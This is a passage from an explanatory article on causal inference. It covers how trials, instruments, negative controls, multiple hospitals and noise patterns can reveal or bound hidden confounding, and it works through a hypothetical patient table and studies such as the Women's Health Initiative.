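Going from 1,000 to 92,000 records reduced the total width of the outer band from 0.16 to 0.04. But the actual share of working mothers stayed inside the inner range, so the extra records could not settle the question. Adding the instrument to the original 1,000 records narrowed the inner range by about a third.

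The same pattern holds for the effect of having more than two children rather than exactly two. The inner range was −0.57 to 0.36 with 92,000 records and no instrument, and a narrower −0.33 to 0.22 with 2,000 records and the instrument. Rahman and colleagues say their bounds suggest a negative effect, in line with Angrist and Evans's estimate of −0.12. But a range that extends to 0.22 doesn't determine the sign, and under their own rule, they would need another variable.

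### Limits of the method

The method requires discrete variables and a known causal graph. Rahman and colleagues tested graphs with arrows that shouldn't be there, which only widened the ranges. Leaving out a real arrow is more dangerous. If the graph for the patient table has no hidden common cause, the method treats the effect as identifiable and recommends the treatment, even in world B, because it relies on the graph rather than the records to establish whether hidden confounding is possible.

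The search also takes a lot of computation. For each candidate distribution, two neural networks are trained to match it, one while making the effect as high as possible and the other while making it as low as possible. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 18 yes-or-no variables, checking 100 to 200 candidates took six to seven hours on machines with two graphics cards.

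A search over so few candidates can miss the ones that matter. With fewer ranges, the intersection is larger and the union is smaller, so a hospital using the method may stop collecting records too early or recommend a treatment too early, respectively. The networks can add to this problem because neural methods for computing such bounds may overfit the data and be overconfident, according to *Decomposing Epistemic Uncertainty for Causal Decision Making*, an earlier version of the work.

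### A randomised trial beside the records

A randomized trial is the most direct way to distinguish world A from world B. If the hospital randomly assigned the treatment to 50 of 100 new patients, the expected difference in recovery rate would be 0.6 in world A and 0 in world B. The standard error would be at most 0.1, so even this small trial would almost certainly show which world is real.

Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose the simplest version of this comparison. They estimate the difference in average outcomes in the trial and in the observational records, then resample both data sets to check whether chance could explain the gap. If it could, they suggest that hidden confounding may be absent and researchers can combine the data.

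That step is risky. If the true effect is 0.3 and the trial has only 10 patients in each group, the standard error is about 0.21, so the test would miss the gap between 0.3 and 0.6 about 70 percent of the time.

Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that a larger trial doesn't fully solve this problem when effects vary with continuous covariates such as age. Suppose an estimate is accurate for almost everyone but badly wrong for a narrow group that makes up one in a million patients. A trial of 1,000 people would almost certainly include none of them, so its results would look the same as if the estimate were accurate for everyone. Any larger trial could miss an even narrower group. A trial can therefore show that an estimate is wrong, but it can't confirm that the estimate is within some tolerance for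 every kind of patient. Confirming that requires assuming that the error changes smoothly with the covariates, as Fawkes and colleagues do with a Gaussian process.

The theorem is less discouraging for a single average effect. In the patient table, where everyone has the same covariates, a large enough trial could confirm that this effect is within 0.05 of 0.6.

### Measuring Γ with a trial

Trial results can help set Γ, which otherwise has to be assumed. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) start at Γ = 1 and raise it until the range of effects from the observational records is compatible with the trial result. The value at which they stop is a lower bound on the true strength of hidden confounding.

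For the patient table, the lower end of the sharp range is 0.8 − 0.2Γ, for Γ up to 4. If a large trial found no effect, Γ would have to be at least 4, which is its true value in world B. If the trial found an effect of 0.3, Γ would have to be at least 2.5, but its true value could be higher. In the earlier example with an effect of 0.3, a hidden trait that accounted for a quarter of the unexplained variance changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 4. This lower bound is close to the true value only if the hidden variable strongly predicts the outcome. A trial can't provide a useful upper bound on Γ without further assumptions, for the reason Fawkes and colleagues give.

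De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational study and trial also disagreed. The observational study suggested that hormone therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, while the trial suggested that it raised their risk. Researchers later traced much of the disagreement to how long women had already been taking hormones. The critical value below is the Γ at which the observational result could be zero. If the lower bound exceeds this value, the study is too confounded to support its conclusion.

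| Outcome | Women included | Critical value of Γ | Lower bound on Γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease | No earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

The method rejects the heart disease result for all women but not for women without earlier hormone use, which fits the explanation researchers had found. It also rejects both stroke results, where experts suspect further confounders. A test for any confounding would have rejected all four results. Still, the heart disease result that was not rejected passed by a margin of 0.008, and its critical value was 1.017, so almost any hidden confounding could overturn it.

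### When the trial and the records disagree

A gap between a trial and observational records isn't always due to confounding. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) lists other reasons, including different eligibility criteria, treatment definitions and lengths of follow-up. A hospital's patients could also differ from the trial's in ways that neither data set records, and the treatment might work better for one group.

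*Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) suggests comparing several trials with one another before comparing them with the observational records. Confounding can't explain a difference between trials, so if patients with the same covariates respond differently in different trials, something unrecorded is changing the effect. If the trials agree, a gap between them and the records is better evidence of confounding. The trials could also agree because they all recruited similar people, so this check works best when the trials took place in very different settings.

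Another possible cause is a badly fitted model. Cui and Yang (2026) check for this in *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study*. They divide the trial patients into groups and compare the model's average predicted effect in each group with the trial's difference in outcomes. If the predictions don't match the trial, they repeat the comparison on observational records held back from training. Those records contain the same confounding as the training data, so a well-fitted model should match them even if its causal conclusions are wrong. If the model matches the held-back records but not the trial, the mismatch points to hidden confounding. If it matches neither, it fits badly, and hidden confounding may also be present.

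In simulations, this worked as intended. When Cui and Yang hid a confounder, the trial comparison failed more often as the data grew, while the comparison on held-back records failed only about as often as expected by chance. When they instead left a squared term out of the model, both comparisons failed increasingly often.

These comparisons don't cover patients who differ from those in the trial. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also note that their test can't detect biases that cancel out on average, for example if the benefit estimated from the records is too high for men and too low by the same amount for women.

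### An instrument

Suppose the hospital randomly assigned its 1,000 patients to two wards of equal size, and doctors treated 70 percent of patients in the north ward and 30 percent in the south ward. If the ward is a valid instrument, comparing outcomes between the wards can distinguish world A from world B, even though the table for the whole hospital is the same in both.

| | World A | World B |
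| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery rate, north ward | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Recovery rate, south ward | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Recovery rate among treated patients, north ward | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Recovery rate among treated patients, south ward | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the world B figures, we assume that doctors in the north ward treat every sturdy patient and 40 percent of the others, while doctors in the south ward treat 60 percent of sturdy patients and no others.

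With a valid instrument and no hidden confounding, treated patients should recover equally often in both wards. They do in world A but not in world B, so the hidden confounder becomes detectable. Dividing the difference in recovery rates between the wards by the difference in treatment rates gives an estimate of the effect, which is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 in world A and 0 in world B.

Data can also expose some invalid instruments. Suppose 70 percent of patients in one ward got the treatment and recovered, while 50 percent in the other got it and didn't recover. Since the wards have similar patients, at least 70 percent of all patients would recover with treatment and at least 50 percent would not, which is impossible because the two groups add up to more than 100 percent. So the ward must affect recovery in some way other than through the treatment, perhaps through better nursing. Rahman and colleagues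 use such inequalities to discard candidate distributions that no valid instrument could produce. An instrument that satisfies these inequalities may still be invalid.

In the family-size study, for example, two children of the same sex might share clothes and a bedroom more easily. If that affects whether their mother needs to work, the instrument influences the outcome other than through family size. Angrist and Evans's estimate of −0.12 also applies only to mothers who had a third child because the first two were of the same sex. It may not hold for mothers who would have had three children anyway. Armendariz and Huber have extended their test to check whether such local estimates hold more widely.

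### Proxies and negative controls

A negative control is a variable that the treatment can't affect but a hidden confounder probably would. The grip test in world B is an example, because every patient took it before treatment. Of the 500 treated patients, 370 passed, compared with 130 of the 500 untreated patients. If we analyze the test result as an outcome, the estimated effect of treatment is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, although the true effect is zero. If doctors had assigned treatment by coin toss, the pass rates would have been about equal.

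Liu and Xie trace checks with such pseudo-outcomes and checks with pseudo-treatments to the 1980s. A pseudo-treatment check compares two groups that both went without the real treatment, so any difference between them must also come from something other than the treatment.

These checks assume that the control variable responds to the same hidden causes as the real outcome. If doctors selected patients by how well their families could care for them, the grip test might show no difference even though the estimated effect was badly biased. The test can also show a difference when the estimate is unbiased, because treated and untreated patients may differ in grip strength even if grip strength has nothing to do with recovery. A difference in a negative control therefore shows that the groups aren't alike, but not how biased the estimated effect is. De Bartolomeis and colleagues add that tests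 for any confounding at all, including those based on negative controls and instruments, will reject a large enough study even if its confounding is negligible.

A proxy is more useful alongside a trial. In one simulation, Cui and Yang assumed that the trial had recorded the confounder missing from the observational data. They detected the bias most often when they grouped the trial patients by this variable, because the bias then differed clearly between groups. In the hospital's case, grouping trial patients by their grip test results could help in a similar way, though with more noise.

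### Several hospitals

Records from several hospitals can reveal a confounder without a trial. Suppose the treatment has no effect at any hospital, and doctors at every hospital treat 80 percent of sturdy patients and 20 percent of the others. The hospitals differ only in the share of their patients who are sturdy.

| Share of sturdy patients (unrecorded) | Share treated | Recovery rate, treated | Recovery rate, untreated |
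| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Hospitals that treat more patients also have higher recovery rates in both groups. If doctors' habits are unrelated to how patients respond, this pattern would be unlikely without a hidden variable that affects both treatment and recovery.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, base a test on this idea. They fit one model of treatment and one of the outcome in each hospital, then measure how strongly the coefficients of the two models vary together across hospitals. They shuffle the pairs of models and measure again to judge whether the relationship is more than chance. The test assumes that treatment decisions and patients' responses vary independently from one hospital to the next. It also requires either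 the doctors' habits or the hidden variable to differ between hospitals, so it would detect nothing if every hospital were a copy of world B.

Karlsson and Krijthe tried the test on records of American twins born between 1989 and 1991, using states of birth in place of hospitals. They simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on five recorded variables, then hid some of these variables. The test detected the hidden confounders more often than two rival tests, including their earlier one from *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*. When all five variables were visible, it falsely reported hidden confounding less than 5 percent of the time. In simulations, adding environments improved detection faster than adding records within each environment, so adding a new hospital may help more than adding many patients at the old ones.

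The test fails if its assumption is wrong. For example, a wealthy hospital might both use the drug more often and provide better nursing. The table would then show a similar pattern even if every hospital assigned the drug by coin toss. A poorly chosen model can also produce wrong results. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight lines to curved relationships, the test raised too many false alarms.

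### The shape of the noise

With strong enough assumptions about noise, even a single data set can reveal a hidden confounder. Suppose the treatment is a dose that doctors set at −2, 0 or 2 relative to the usual amount. A hidden variable U is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The dose is U plus or minus 1, depending on an independent coin toss. The outcome is U, so the dose has no effect.

A regression of the outcome on the dose gives a slope of 0.5. At a dose of 2, the outcome is always 1, as the line predicts. The line also fits perfectly at −2. But at a dose of 0 it predicts 0, while the outcome is −1 or 1. The unexplained variance is therefore 0 at the extreme doses and 1 in the middle.

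If we assume that the dose has a linear effect and that, without confounding, the noise would be the same at every dose, this pattern in the unexplained variance reveals the confounder. Without the assumption about noise, the same records could come from a drug with a real effect of 0.5 per unit and outcomes that are unpredictable only at the usual dose.

The clue also disappears if the hidden variable and the coin toss both follow bell curves. The leftover noise then has the same variance at every dose, as in the CausalPy simulation. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* notes that another method for a single data set, published by Janzing and Schölkopf in 2018, also works only for linear models. The patient table provides even less evidence about confounding, because the recovery rate determines the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.
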